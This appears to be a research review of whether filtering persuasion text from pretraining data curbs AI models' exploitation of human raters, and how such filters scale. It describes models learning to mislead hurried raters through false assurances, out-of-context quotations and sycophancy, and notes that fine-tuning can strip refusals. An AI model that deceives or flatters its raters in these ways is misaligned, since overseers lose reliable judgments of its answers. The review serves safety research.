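# Does filtering persuasion text from training data still work on larger language models?

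## What persuasion filtering is and what it would mean for it to survive scaling

Persuasion filtering is a proposed safety measure that would remove text that teaches or displays persuasion and manipulation from the data used in a large language model's initial training. The aim is to make the finished model worse at talking people into approving bad answers. Developers already filter training text for quality, and some have tested filters that remove knowledge about weapons. It is not yet known whether a persuasion filter would help at all, or whether any benefit would last as models grow.

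### Pretraining, ratings and rater exploitation

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence of training stages that most developers now use. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. It is then trained on human preferences.

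In the best-known version of that last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices so that it can score new answers by predicted approval. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher. Whether an answer is true affects its score only through the raters' judgments, which are sometimes wrong.

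Rater exploitation means winning approval through raters' mistakes rather than better answers. Suppose a rater has five minutes to judge an answer about a long story. The answer gets a character's motive wrong, but it supports the error with a quotation taken out of context and claims that every scene has been checked. The rater approves it because there is no time to reread the story. If this happens often enough, the reward model comes to score such quotations and claims highly, and reinforcement learning makes them more common whether or not accuracy improves.

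In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made models more convincing without making them better at answering reading questions or solving programming problems. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers, then compared the verdicts with the known correct ones. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. This can happen even if developers don't want it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that RLHF without constraints probably creates an incentive to get approval by any available means, only in the sense that the behaviour raises reward during training.

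### The proposal

The simplest argument for persuasion filtering is that a model never trained on persuasion should be worse at exploiting raters. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviors a model already shows occasionally, so if pretraining contained no examples of false assurance, flattery or slanted framing, raters should see less of them to reward. Carroll and colleagues lend this some support because they regard imitation of human text, including novels, as the simplest way for a language model to pick up manipulation. *Deep Ignorance*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, similarly argues that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker, even after someone has removed its refusals.

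Recent work on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, also suggests looking at the earlier stages of training. Sycophancy is one way of exploiting a rater, and researchers have usually blamed preference training for it. Yang and colleagues tested three open models after each stage. On all three benchmarks, every model's sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 saved checkpoints. In most lineages, the model already gave way to a user's opinion or pushback before post-training (everything after pretraining), and later stages increased or reduced this tendency.

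But the same two studies suggest that a filter applied only to the pretraining corpus might target the wrong data. In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, Huang and Cai measured how much an opposing opinion raised the probability that the model would abandon its first answer. That increase grew from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when instruction-style text entered a late phase of training. In another model, Apertus v1 8B, opposing opinions had little effect until supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues scored training data against an internal direction that they had linked to sycophancy. Pretraining text scored lowest in all three models (for one of them they had to use a stand-in corpus), and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model all came from supervised fine-tuning. Neither team removed any text and retrained, so these findings are associations.

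### How a filter works

Filtering starts with labeling a sample of documents by whether they belong to the target domain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted models that knew little medicine. For the document-level version of their filter, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 label a sample drawn from 128,000 papers and web pages. A developer uses such labels to train a classifier that estimates the probability that a new document belongs to the target domain. The classifier has to be small because it must run over the entire corpus. The developer then picks a threshold and drops every document that scores above it.

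A filter's precision is the share of the text it removes that belongs to the target domain, and its recall is the share of all target-domain text that it removes. A lower threshold removes more of the target text but also more unrelated text. The F1 score combines the two measures as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Rathi and Radford's document classifier reached an F1 of 0.94 on held-out web pages. They also built a finer filter that marks individual tokens, so that a whole page isn't removed because of one medical sentence.

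Even an accurate filter misclassifies a lot of text in a corpus of modern size. If 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus were about persuasion (an invented figure), a filter with 95% recall and 90% precision would miss five billion tokens of persuasion text and remove over ten billion tokens of other text.

### Why persuasion is hard to mark off

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, applied a classifier of this sort at Anthropic to text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such subjects, like medicine, have a specialized vocabulary, whereas persuasion mostly uses common words and appears in advertising, fiction, negotiation, therapy and ordinary argument. Rathi and Radford draw a similar contrast between medicine and toxic language. Removing medical text from the training data removes nearly all uses of medical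 terms, but removing toxic text leaves the same words in harmless contexts. Persuasion seems much more like toxicity in this respect.

Existing definitions are not enough for a labeller to decide which texts count as persuasion or manipulation. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) collect several, including one that treats AI persuasion as any "process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users". By that standard, a good encyclopedia article is persuasive. Manipulation is narrower, but Carroll and colleagues find that accounts of it depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and a classifier has only the text. They give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real. The same sentences would not be manipulative in a safety report.

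Filtering also requires a choice between removing text about persuasion and removing text that persuades well. Text about persuasion is easier to catch, at least in the case of textbooks and sales manuals. Text that persuades well may be very hard to identify. In one prompting test in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models saw paraphrases of two messages, only one of which had persuaded its reader, and had to choose the more persuasive. They were right 50–54% of the time, close to chance. This result comes from a single method that the researchers then dropped, so it doesn't show how well a trained classifier could do.

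A narrow filter removes manuals on persuasion but leaves in novels that depict con men, while a wide one also removes much of the fiction and argument from which a model learns to write and reason. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) interpret the existing experiments as showing that filters build durable safeguards when they cover an entire field of science or engineering, but not when they target simpler propensities such as toxicity. Persuasion is partly a field of knowledge and partly a way of behaving, so it is not obvious which finding applies.

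### Knowledge, ability and tendency

Filtering might change what a model knows about persuasion, how well it can influence people, or how often it tries to. One of these can change without the others. Plenty of salespeople ask for a small favour before a large one without having heard psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, and a student can define the term without being able to sell anything. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar gap in their own work. Their classifier finds text related to medical knowledge, while the ideal filter would find any text that improves a model's medical ability, some of which may look unrelated to medicine.

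Tendency can shift without much change in the other two. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes a model that usually gave balanced replies until the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless examples of persuasion. The model then argued for plainly harmful claims in 4% of cases, up from none. The effect is small, but it seems unlikely that the fine-tuning taught the model to argue from scratch.

How often a model exploits its raters depends on both its ability and its tendency to do so. A filtered model could fail a quiz on named persuasion techniques and still fool its raters as often as before, so such a quiz is a poor test of whether filtering works.

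### The benefit and the shapes it could take

To ask whether the benefit survives scaling, one needs a definition of it. Train two models of size N alike, one on the full corpus (the unfiltered baseline) and one on the filtered corpus, and put both through the same training on ratings. Let E be the rate at which each then exploits its raters. The benefit is

B(N) = E_unfiltered(N) − E_filtered(N).

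N is scale, meaning the number of parameters and the amount of training compute, which usually grow together. E could be the false positive rate that Wen and colleagues used, which is the share of a model's wrong answers that hurried raters accept. A filter that made the model write badly about everything would also lower E, so the comparison is fair only if the filtered model keeps its skill in the domains the filter was meant to leave intact.

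The table below uses invented numbers. In each row, the unfiltered baseline exploits its raters on 20% of wrong answers at the small size, 30% at the medium and 40% at the large.

| Shape of the benefit | Filtered model's rate (small / medium / large) | Benefit in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | 18 / 24 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 12 |
| Flat | 14 / 24 / 34 | 6 / 6 / 6 |
| Shrinking | 10 / 24 / 38 | 10 / 6 / 2 |
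| Rising, then falling | 18 / 24 / 39 | 2 / 6 / 1 |

An experiment at the medium size alone would find a benefit of six points in all four worlds. Adding the small size would still not distinguish the first row from the last. Even in the flat row, filtering could remove a smaller share of the problem as models grow, because six points is 30% of 20 but only 15% of 40.

Each of these curves is plausible. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, up to 1.8 billion parameters, when expressed as a compute slowdown (how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on medical text). A different kind of filtering provides a precedent for a shrinking benefit. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of the web with five versions cleaned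 by standard filters, most of them meant to raise quality. The smallest model, at 15 million parameters, did better with most of the cleaned versions than with the raw sample, and there was no sign that this would reverse. From 330 million parameters upward, models that trained for long enough did best on the raw sample. This result does not carry over directly to persuasion filters, which are meant to suppress something rather than improve general prediction, but it shows that a filter's advantage at small sizes can vanish and then reverse.

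Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model might learn the filtered subject from the few samples their method misses, or from examples in its prompt. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

### How a filtered model could regain the ability

There are four ways a filtered model might still acquire the ability to persuade, and we call all of them reacquisition.

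- **Residual text.** The filter misses some persuasion text, and a larger model may need less of it to learn the same thing.
- **Inference.** A model may work out how to influence people from facts scattered across innocent documents about psychology, conversation and incentives (out-of-context reasoning), or from formal theory such as the economists' Bayesian persuasion, which studies what a sender should reveal to sway a rational receiver.
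- **Later training.** Fine-tuning data may contain the missing patterns, and raters may reward them when the model stumbles on them.
- **The prompt.** A user, a document or a search tool may put persuasive examples or instructions in front of the model while it is working.

### The state of direct evidence

Searches of arXiv and the wider web up to autumn 2026 found no experiment that removes persuasion text from pretraining data and measures the effect, at one model size or at several, so B(N) appears to have no measured value at any N. A decisive test would need matched pairs of models at several sizes, with each pair judged by real raters.

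*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports the closest experiment to persuasion filtering, which targeted a disposition. Researchers filtered out text about misaligned AI, worried that models imitate what they read about themselves, and added synthetic text in which AI systems behave well. With the added text, filtering gave the pretrained models only marginal gains on misalignment tests, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training. Filtering persuasion might have a different effect, because text about AI is a much smaller category than text meant to persuade people, and the added text may have provided benefits that filtering would otherwise have provided. Rathi and Radford suspect that their medical results extend to filtering for character traits, dangerous tendencies and scheming, but they did not test this.

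## Experiments in which filtering medical text works better on larger models

The main evidence that filtering could become more useful as models grow comes from Rathi and Radford's medical experiments. Across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering set the larger ones back further. How strongly this supports filtering persuasion text depends on how the setback is measured and on how similar persuasion is to medicine.

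### The experiment

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because they couldn't train models large enough to have such abilities, and a small model can partly learn medicine. Of the subjects they wanted the models to keep, biology was the closest to medicine. They took all the training text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even the 1.8-billion-parameter models did badly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text, which left little for a filter to remove.

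The experiments compared three filters. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier marks as medical. Token masking keeps the page and lets the model read the medical words as context, but doesn't train it to predict them. Token removal also replaces those words with a blank placeholder, so the model can't read them either.

The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, and in 37% of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many medical sentences behind.

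Rathi and Radford labeled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which respond to a recognizable topic. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole corpus. The classifier's F1 on held-out web pages was 0.89.

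The main measure was loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Rathi and Radford measured it on medical papers, biology papers and papers on other subjects. They also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice medical exams and open-ended answers to common health questions. They had tried such tests on smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones scored too poorly for a useful comparison with the filtered ones. The finding that filtering works better on larger models is therefore about predicting medical text, and the exam results come from only one model size.

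### What the filtered models lost

At 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, while filtering documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. A 30-fold slowdown means that an unfiltered model could have predicted medical text as well as the filtered one with about a thirtieth of the compute. Both effects were smaller in smaller models.

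These figures can be converted into model sizes because Rathi and Radford gave each model training text roughly in proportion to its size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. On that basis, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters would, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million. Their series begins at 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the baseline curve or on an extra small model (their list of architectures includes one with 13 million parameters), and it is safer to read it as "thousands".

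Filtering also greatly lowered medical exam scores, to close to chance on both MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, which covers the American licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. In a separate test at 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the filters' strictness, removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering consistently harmed biology less than document filtering did.

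In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training rather than at the start. So a developer would have to decide what to filter before training began.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer to the free-response questions was relevant, coherent and correct. Token filtering reduced correctness tenfold according to one part of the paper and up to twentyfold according to another, and it reduced relevance and coherence three- or fourfold. Document filtering caused smaller drops. The filtered models did about as well as the baseline on ordinary, non-medical requests.

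Some of the published answers are nonsense. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with token masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model gave a more plausible wrong answer, listing *Salmonella*, undercooked meat and mold toxins, and advised adults at risk to avoid raw eggs. A hurried rater might well accept that answer. These are only a few samples, but they show that a model can lose its knowledge of a subject and still give confident-sounding answers, which weakens the case that filtering will protect raters.

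### How to calculate a compute slowdown

No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss always remains. As developers train larger models on more text, the excess loss above that minimum falls roughly as a power of compute. Suppose that with training compute C, the excess loss on the target domain is C^−a for an unfiltered model and C^−b for a filtered model. The filtered model learns the domain more slowly, so b is smaller than a.

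To find the slowdown, take a filtered model trained with compute C and ask how much compute, C_u, an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

C_u^−a = C^−b, and therefore C_u = C^(b/a).

The compute slowdown is the first amount divided by the second:

S(C) = C / C_u = C^(1 − b/a).

Since b is smaller than a, the exponent is positive and the slowdown grows with compute. Rathi and Radford made the same comparison with measured losses. They connected the baseline models' results on a logarithmic plot and read off how much compute the baseline would have needed to match each filtered model. On medical text, their filtered models did have smaller exponents than the baseline.

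Here is an invented example with a = 0.10 and b = 0.06, which makes the slowdown C^0.4. The units of compute are arbitrary.

| Compute | Excess loss, unfiltered | Excess loss, filtered | Gap in loss | Compute slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^4 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.18 | about 40 |
| 10^6 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | about 250 |
| 10^8 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 | about 1,600 |

The slowdown rises fortyfold from the first row to the last, but the gap in loss hardly changes, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before. The same gap therefore corresponds to more compute in a large model than in a small one. With these exponents, the gap is widest at a compute of about 350,000 and then slowly narrows. At 10^16, the gap would be 0.08 and the slowdown 2.5 million.

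Meanwhile, filtered models get better at predicting the target text as they get larger, which the filter was supposed to prevent. Their excess loss falls from 0.58 to 0.33, so the largest filtered model predicts the target text better than the smallest unfiltered one. Filtering can therefore become "more effective with scale", in Rathi and Radford's sense, while filtered models grow steadily more capable in the target domain.

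This matters for persuasion because raters have to deal with the filtered model as it is. Converting a slowdown into the benefit B(N) requires knowing how rater exploitation depends on skill. If a fairly small model can already get most of its well-written wrong answers past hurried raters, a filter that set a large model back to that level would produce a big slowdown but almost no benefit.

### Similar results for proteins and other subjects

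*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which the gap widens while the filtered models improve. The models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and range from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained versions with and without virus proteins. In one test, the models predicted which mutations would damage a protein's function, and the researchers scored the predictions by rank correlation with laboratory measurements (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

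On viral proteins, the unfiltered models' average correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest, while the filtered models' rose by 0.071. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. The gap on viral proteins was 0.124 at 3 billion parameters, and nearly all of it appeared as the models grew. So filtering blocked most of the improvement that came with size, though the filtered models kept an estimated 36% of it (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%).

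In this experiment, unlike the medical one, models of every size trained on the same number of tokens, so only the number of parameters increased. Maiwald and colleagues also trained just one model for each combination of size and filter, which makes the comparison between sizes less certain. The results also varied a lot around the average. At 3 billion parameters, the team could be confident that the filter had made mutation predictions worse only for retroviruses. The unfiltered models were better at modeling retrovirus sequences than those of any other virus family, so their performance had further to fall.

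Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained the largest language models in a comparison of this kind, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They mainly wanted to build a model with removable parts for sensitive subjects, but for comparison they also trained ordinary filtered models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The corpus was mostly web text and code, with another 1% covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Of those four subjects, the filtered models in the scaling experiment were trained only on virology.

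Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio, the fraction of the baseline's training it took to match the filtered model. A lower ratio means a larger slowdown. On the subjects they had removed, the ratio fell as the models grew, which agrees with the direction of the medical results. On general text and virology, it stayed roughly steady. Their ratios can't be compared directly with Rathi and Radford's numbers, because Roland and colleagues compare each filtered model with an earlier stage of a baseline of the same size, whereas Rathi and Radford compare theirs with a smaller, fully trained baseline. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters.

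Roland and colleagues also suggest a reason for the trend, though they offer it as speculation and didn't test it. Most of a small model's progress on any subject comes from learning grammar, common words and the usual layout of a document. It can learn these from other text, so filtering makes little difference. A larger model has already learned them, so more of its further progress on nuclear physics has to come from training on text about nuclear physics. A filtered model can't make that progress, so it falls further behind an unfiltered one. This explanation fits all three sets of results.

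### Why the trend could reverse

If sufficiently capable models can learn from their prompts or from passages the filter misses, filtering might become more effective as models grow to a certain size and less effective beyond it. Rathi and Radford call this possibility "U-shaped" scaling. They tested the effect of mislabeled text, but only in models of up to 521 million parameters. They ask for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Neither their models nor those of Roland and colleagues are that large, and commercial models are generally thought to be far larger.

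Increasing a model's size has two opposing effects on filtering. A larger share of the model's progress depends on specialized text, which makes a filter more effective, but the model also gets better at learning from very little text, which makes a filter less effective. In the subjects researchers have tried, the first effect has been stronger up to 5 billion parameters. These experiments don't show whether the second would become stronger in larger models, or at what size.

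Rathi and Radford think that filtering would still be worthwhile after such a reversal. A model that had to work out a filtered subject for itself would probably do so in its written reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more chances to notice. This argument seems right for a task like designing a treatment, which takes many steps. It is less reassuring for persuasion, because flattering someone or claiming to have checked an answer can take a single sentence and no visible planning.

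### What carries over to persuasion

Medicine contains many facts that a model can't work out from reading about other subjects, such as which bacterium causes botulism. Persuasion has some content like this, including the names of sales techniques and the results of experiments on them. But much of what a model needs to persuade a rater is ordinary knowledge about people, such as that they like others to agree with them, trust specific details, and get tired of checking things. A model can learn this from almost any writing about people.

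This difference matters if Roland and colleagues are right that the gap widens when the unfiltered model's later progress depends on text the filtered model never sees. If a large model becomes more persuasive mainly because it understands people and writes well, the filtered model can make most of the same progress, and the gap may not widen at all.

A filtered model's loss should level off above the baseline's if the retained text lacks the necessary facts, leaving a gap at any model size. If the retained text conveys the same lessons less directly, the filtered model would still learn them, but later, as in the invented example. Persuasion seems closer to the second case, although text on specific techniques might be closer to the first.

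The medical experiment also did not remove the kind of text that a persuasion filter would have to remove. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine excludes psychology, psychiatry and mental illness, so their filtered models could still learn from text about how people think, what they fear and how therapists talk to patients.

For persuasion, the roughly 30-fold slowdown from filtering out whole medical documents is probably a better guide than the 7,000-fold slowdown from token removal. Token removal did so well partly because the classifier could pick out medical words and phrases and leave the rest of the page alone. It is hard to see which words to remove from a sentence like "I've gone through every chapter and this is the only reading that fits", which is manipulative only if it is false. A persuasion filter would therefore probably have to remove whole documents in many cases.

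Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions. The model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the baseline and still answered ordinary requests, while the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The success of token removal was surprising because earlier researchers had found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognizing toxicity, which made it harder to train them to respond to it properly. A model without medical knowledge might have had the same trouble with health questions. Rathi and Radford explained the difference by contrasting medicine with a diffuse trait like toxicity.

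Their explanation is that the token-removal model only has to detect words it has never learned to use. To check this, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Classifiers trained on the filtered models separated medical text from other text nearly as well as those trained on the baseline. The models trained with token filtering could therefore detect that a subject was unfamiliar, but their activity was much less useful for distinguishing between unfamiliar subjects, such as neurology and infectious disease.

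Unfamiliar wording would not help a model recognize manipulation, because flattery and false assurance use common words. Filtering out persuasion text might therefore leave a model still able to write flattery and false assurance but worse at recognizing them, which would make it harder to train the model to stop. No one has tested this for persuasion, but the research on toxicity is a reason to take it seriously.

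One of Roland and colleagues' smaller experiments is a little closer to filtering a diffuse target. They trained models with 26 million parameters on synthetic children's stories and removed every story on certain topics. One of these topics was a deadline or time limit, which can come up in a story about anything. The filtered model's compute ratio on those stories was 0.65, a slowdown of only about 1.5 times, possibly because the remaining stories use the same everyday language. This single result from a very small model can't show how the effect changes with scale, but it does show that filtering can be weak when the remaining text has much in common with the target.

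The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees with Casper and colleagues that filters seem less effective against behaviors than against whole fields of knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest research on filtering documents by their effect on the model instead of their topic, which might help. An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, describes an attempt to do this with fine-tuning data. The researchers estimated how much each of 25,000 documents contributed to a particular behavior, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. Removing the top 10% worked no better than removing 10% at random, and refusal was the only behavior that fell significantly. This could mean that the estimates were poor or that a behavior depends a little on a great many documents, and pretraining may be different.

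A stricter filter might catch more text on a diffuse subject, but it would also damage the model's knowledge of related subjects. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, as hacking is with computer security. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) shows that this damage can grow even when the subject is well defined. It tested a weak and a strict filter for removing biology from a training corpus, and expressed the resulting losses as a slowdown factor in compute. Both filters produced a slowdown of 20 to 25 on biology. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, which it aimed to preserve, the slowdown was about 1.1 with the weak filter and 3 with the strict one. Similar damage from a persuasion filter would affect fiction, argument and personal advice.

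## Filtering weapons-related knowledge in larger models and at frontier developers

Researchers and AI companies have also tried filtering out weapons-related knowledge, in some cases in larger models than those in the medical and protein experiments. The results conflict. EleutherAI kept a 6.9-billion-parameter model almost entirely ignorant of a hazardous part of biology. Anthropic published a smaller success, but one of its employees later explained why the company had decided against the method. OpenAI halved some of the biology text in one model's training data and saw no clear benefit. None of them reported results for the same filter at several model sizes, so we can't use their work to tell whether the trend that Rathi and Radford found up to 1.8 billion parameters continues in larger models. Their work is more useful for understanding how much text a filter has to remove and how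 a model can do well despite filtering.

### A filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters

EleutherAI ran the *Deep Ignorance* study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and a little extra training is enough to remove its refusals, so the researchers wanted a safeguard for these models. They trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the targeted text. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used the background facts tested by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions.

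Their filter started with a list of about 6,000 specialist terms. It kept documents containing fewer than two of them, which made up over 90% of the total. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The whole process took less than 1% of the training compute. In the main stage of pretraining, however, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the total. In their preferred version, they used the classifier only in a shorter final stage with more specialist text, where it kept nearly half of the flagged documents.

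So a filter for one narrow area of biology removed a lot of harmless text. This did little damage to the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

WMDP-Bio is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, while random guessing should get 25%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version of the test, in which the model has to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions and at chance on the harder version.

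The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on relevant papers to teach them the missing knowledge. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, these models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of them, circuit-breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity on a forbidden subject. It failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores.

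Filtering offered much less protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the right one. They could still read and use facts they had never learned, as a model with a search engine would.

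The unfiltered model wasn't very capable either. The researchers trained it only until it scored 50% on the original questions, and it performed worse than other open models of its size. They also tested factual knowledge, and a person planning an attack would need help with much more than that. The study shows that a broad filter can keep knowledge of a subject out of a modest model for a long time, but it doesn't show what would happen with a far more capable one.

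### Anthropic's published experiment

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and the other on data without the text their classifier marked as harmful. They gave both models the same number of documents by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. They describe the models only as "medium" in size and don't report how much text they removed.

Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions about weapons-related subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would get 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report. Performance on prose, code, general knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. The effect is real but small, and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with.

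Their tests of different filters are at least as relevant to persuasion. They compared six kinds of classifier on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harmful content, did best, with an F1 of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a small fine-tuned classifier with an F1 of 0.94.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the small classifier first and then having Sonnet check what it had flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained without any filter. They suggest that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic test documents, and that a prompt may not capture what makes a document harmful. A classifier can therefore do very well in testing and still produce a filter that doesn't work. This risk would be even greater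 with persuasion, because people disagree about how to define it.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, from the model's pretraining data, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

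To test whether filtering the biology data had mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which scored about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology. It didn't, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This mostly tested the effect of halving the biology text, which still leaves a great many papers, and papers repeat each other. Also, o4-mini wasn't an unfiltered version of the same model, so the two could differ in much more than their biology data. The comparison is evidence against the idea that a modest cut in a subject produces a noticeable gap in a capable model's knowledge, but it provides little evidence about a filter that removes nearly everything.

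According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model stayed below the company's "High" level of biological and chemical risk even after OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model generally did worse than o3, another OpenAI model below that level, so the result shouldn't be credited to the filter.

### Claude Opus 4 and Jerry Wei's statement

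Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its *System Card* (2025) for the model, Anthropic says it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out.

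One reason was a trial in which small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups with only the internet scored 25% on average, and groups that also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged the risk acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8, but it considered the result too close to that limit.

Filtering's role is unclear. In 2026, a participant in an online discussion claimed that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related text out of Opus 4's training data in the hope of keeping the model below the threshold, and that the attempt hadn't clearly succeeded. Anthropic's description of the data mentions only "deduplication and classification" among its cleaning and filtering methods, which neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. The deployment measures in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) are mainly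 real-time classifiers that block harmful exchanges, monitoring, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and they do not include pretraining filters.

The discussion was about a post on X by Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic and wrote that the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't suitable. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected the problem to get worse as models rely less on what they have learned and more on research they do with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering for that, but it didn't provide enough assurance.

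One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that such accounts were useful but left out what others would need to judge them. Wei hadn't said how sophisticated the filters were, how much knowledge of dangerous topics fell compared with knowledge of ordinary biology, or whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks. It was also unclear how much of the account came from full-scale experiments and how much from extrapolation. EleutherAI had similarly complained in 2025 that no developer had published its filtering methods, the amount of text it removed or a precise measure of the effect.

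The same researcher also doubted that broad filtering has to remove so much harmless knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* had prevented most of that loss by replacing the dropped documents with extra text on general biology. A company could also give most users a filtered model and train a second version, for registered scientists, on the missing text.

### Why the results differ

Others in the discussion thought more capable models might work out what the filter had removed. People discovered this knowledge in the first place, and a model that understands enough chemistry and biology could in principle rediscover it. General science texts, news reports and fiction would also contain pieces of it. On this view, a model would fill the gap with the same reasoning that makes it useful, so no filter could prevent this without making the model less useful. Critics answered that nobody had shown this happening,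 and that Anthropic might have preferred a cheaper safeguard.

The best-supported alternative explanation is that models look things up. EleutherAI tested the same filtered models with and without the relevant text and found a large difference. Anthropic gave its models search and research tools in its tests of weapons knowledge, so not knowing a subject would have handicapped them less. But tools don't explain why Chen and colleagues' filter still left about two thirds of the above-chance score, because their models were answering ordinary multiple-choice questions.

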